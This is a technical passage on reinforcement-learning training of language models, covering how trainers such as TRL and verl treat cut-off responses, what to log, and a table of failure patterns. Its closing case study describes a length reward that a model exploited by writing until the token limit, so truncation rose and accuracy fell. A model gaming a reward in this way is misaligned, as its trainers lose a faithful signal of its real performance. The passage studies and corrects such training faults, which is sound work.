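One way to check an implementation is to turn off division by the standard deviation, then multiply each response's advantage by its loss mask. The multiplication is necessary because TRL leaves a masked response's advantage unchanged and removes its tokens later.

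| Treatment | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward left as it is | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Every cut-off response scored 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Masking after the baseline | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Masking before the baseline | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Masking after the baseline, with C mistaken for a cut-off response | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

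The same batch can be used to check which denominator the program uses. With masking on, the tester sets the loss of every token to 1 and runs the averaging code on a single device. The resulting loss is 1 if the program divides by the 16 unmasked tokens and 0.5 if it divides by all 32 tokens. It is 0.6 if the program averages within each response and then over all five, and 0.4 if it divides by the number of responses times the token limit, as TRL's `dr_grpo` loss does.

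You can test a critic's code by setting every value to 0.6 and $\gamma = \lambda = 1$. The critic's target for D is then 0 if the program treats the cutoff as a termination, 0.6 if it bootstraps, and 1.2 if it counts the bootstrap value twice. In verl, the target is easier to read than the advantage, because the function normalises the advantages across the batch before returning them.

That normalisation can also make the logs of real runs misleading. The ProRLv2 recipe subtracts the average advantage over all tokens in the batch. Cut-off responses are long and mostly have negative advantages, so they can pull this average down to, say, −0.2. A cut-off response to a hard problem might then have an advantage of −0.125 before the subtraction and +0.075 after it. The shift is the same for every token, so it averages out over many samples, but the sign in the log no longer shows whether the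 trainer is penalising cutoffs.

### What to log

The reward curve alone can't separate better reasoning from more frequent finishing. These measurements can, and most of them are cheap:

- **Truncation rate.** TRL logs it as `completions/clipped_ratio`. The metrics that begin with `clip_ratio` describe PPO's clipping.
- **Overall accuracy**, kept separate from any reward for format or length.
- **Finished accuracy.** If no cut-off response counts as right, this is overall accuracy divided by one minus the truncation rate.
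- **Length by outcome**, with separate averages for right, wrong and cut-off responses. TRL logs the mean length of finished responses, but it records 0 when none finish, which could look like a sudden collapse in length.
- **Repetition**, as the share of all responses, not just of cut-off ones, that reach the limit in a loop.
- **Accuracy at the deployment limit**, on a fixed set of problems, at regular intervals.

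If a critic supplies the reward, the log should also include the share of rewarded responses that are correct, which was only 21% in the test with a 1,024-token limit.

Response length is hard to interpret without the other measurements. *PAEC* found that responses became shorter early in training with every method tested under a 3,072-token limit, and it treats length as a sign of behaviour rather than direct evidence of reasoning quality. Entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are, is also hard to interpret alone. TRL leaves masked responses out of its entropy figure, so turning on the mask can shift the curve even when the model hasn't changed.

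### Patterns and their likely causes

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many responses count as cut off but are well below the limit | The trainer expects a different end token, or prompts are filling the context window | Compare the reported stop reasons with the last tokens, then correct the token or enlarge the window |
| Nearly every response hits the limit from the first step | The limit is too short, or the model never learned to stop | Raise the limit; check that earlier training included the end-of-sequence token |
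| Truncation falls and overall accuracy rises, but finished accuracy doesn't | The model is mainly learning to finish | Judge progress by accuracy at the deployment limit |
| Truncation and finished accuracy rise while overall accuracy falls | Masking before the baseline | Mask after the baseline, or score cut-off responses as failures |
| Training accuracy rises but accuracy at the deployment limit keeps falling | The model is swapping careful reasoning for quick answers | Raise the training limit |
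| Loops become a larger share of all responses | The mask protects them, or they earn a reward for an answer stated earlier | Score them as failures |
| Gradients shrink as truncation rises, with masking on | Masked tokens are in the denominator | Count only unmasked tokens |
| Reward and length rise together while accuracy falls | The reward pays for length | Remove the length reward, or make it fall before the limit |

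These are starting points, since two causes can produce the same curves. Reading twenty cut-off responses will often show which cause is responsible faster than adding another metric.

When the truncation rate is high, NVIDIA suggests raising the token limit or relaxing the "stop properly" penalty. Raising the limit makes sense if the responses are still making progress when they are cut off. Relaxing the penalty is riskier because it rewards the model for correct answers that it fails to end.

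### A reward that paid for running out of tokens

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, produced the last pattern in the table when they reproduced an earlier length reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a limit of 3,072 tokens and a reward of

$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + R_{\text{correct}}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, and $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Length rose quickly, and by step 54 the limit was cutting off 52.9% of responses. Accuracy suffered badly.

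Under the formula, if $L_{\max}$ is the training limit, a response that reaches it with no answer scores 1. A response that finishes after 1,024 tokens has an expected score of 0.33 plus its chance of being right, so the model does better to keep writing unless that chance is above 67%. Cut-off responses still received the failure score, but the length reward outweighed it.

A missing length reward wasn't the problem, because responses became shorter when Xin and colleagues rewarded correctness alone. Their own length reward rises to a peak at half the maximum length and then falls:

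$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & x \le p \\[4pt] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & x > p \end{cases}$$

Here $x = L/L_{\max}$ and $p = 0.5$. The length reward is 1 at the peak and −1 at the limit. Training used this reward and one for correct formatting, with no check of the answers, and truncation stayed low. The model averaged 56.8% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for one trained on correctness.

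That comparison changes the main reward as well as the length reward, so tests of different peaks are better evidence about the length reward's shape. With $p = 1$, the length reward never fell before the limit, and responses again grew until they were cut off. With $p = 0.1$, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy eventually declined. Peaks between 0.4 and 0.8 gave average scores between 55.4% and 57.4%, so the peak's exact position mattered little as long as the length reward fell well before the limit.
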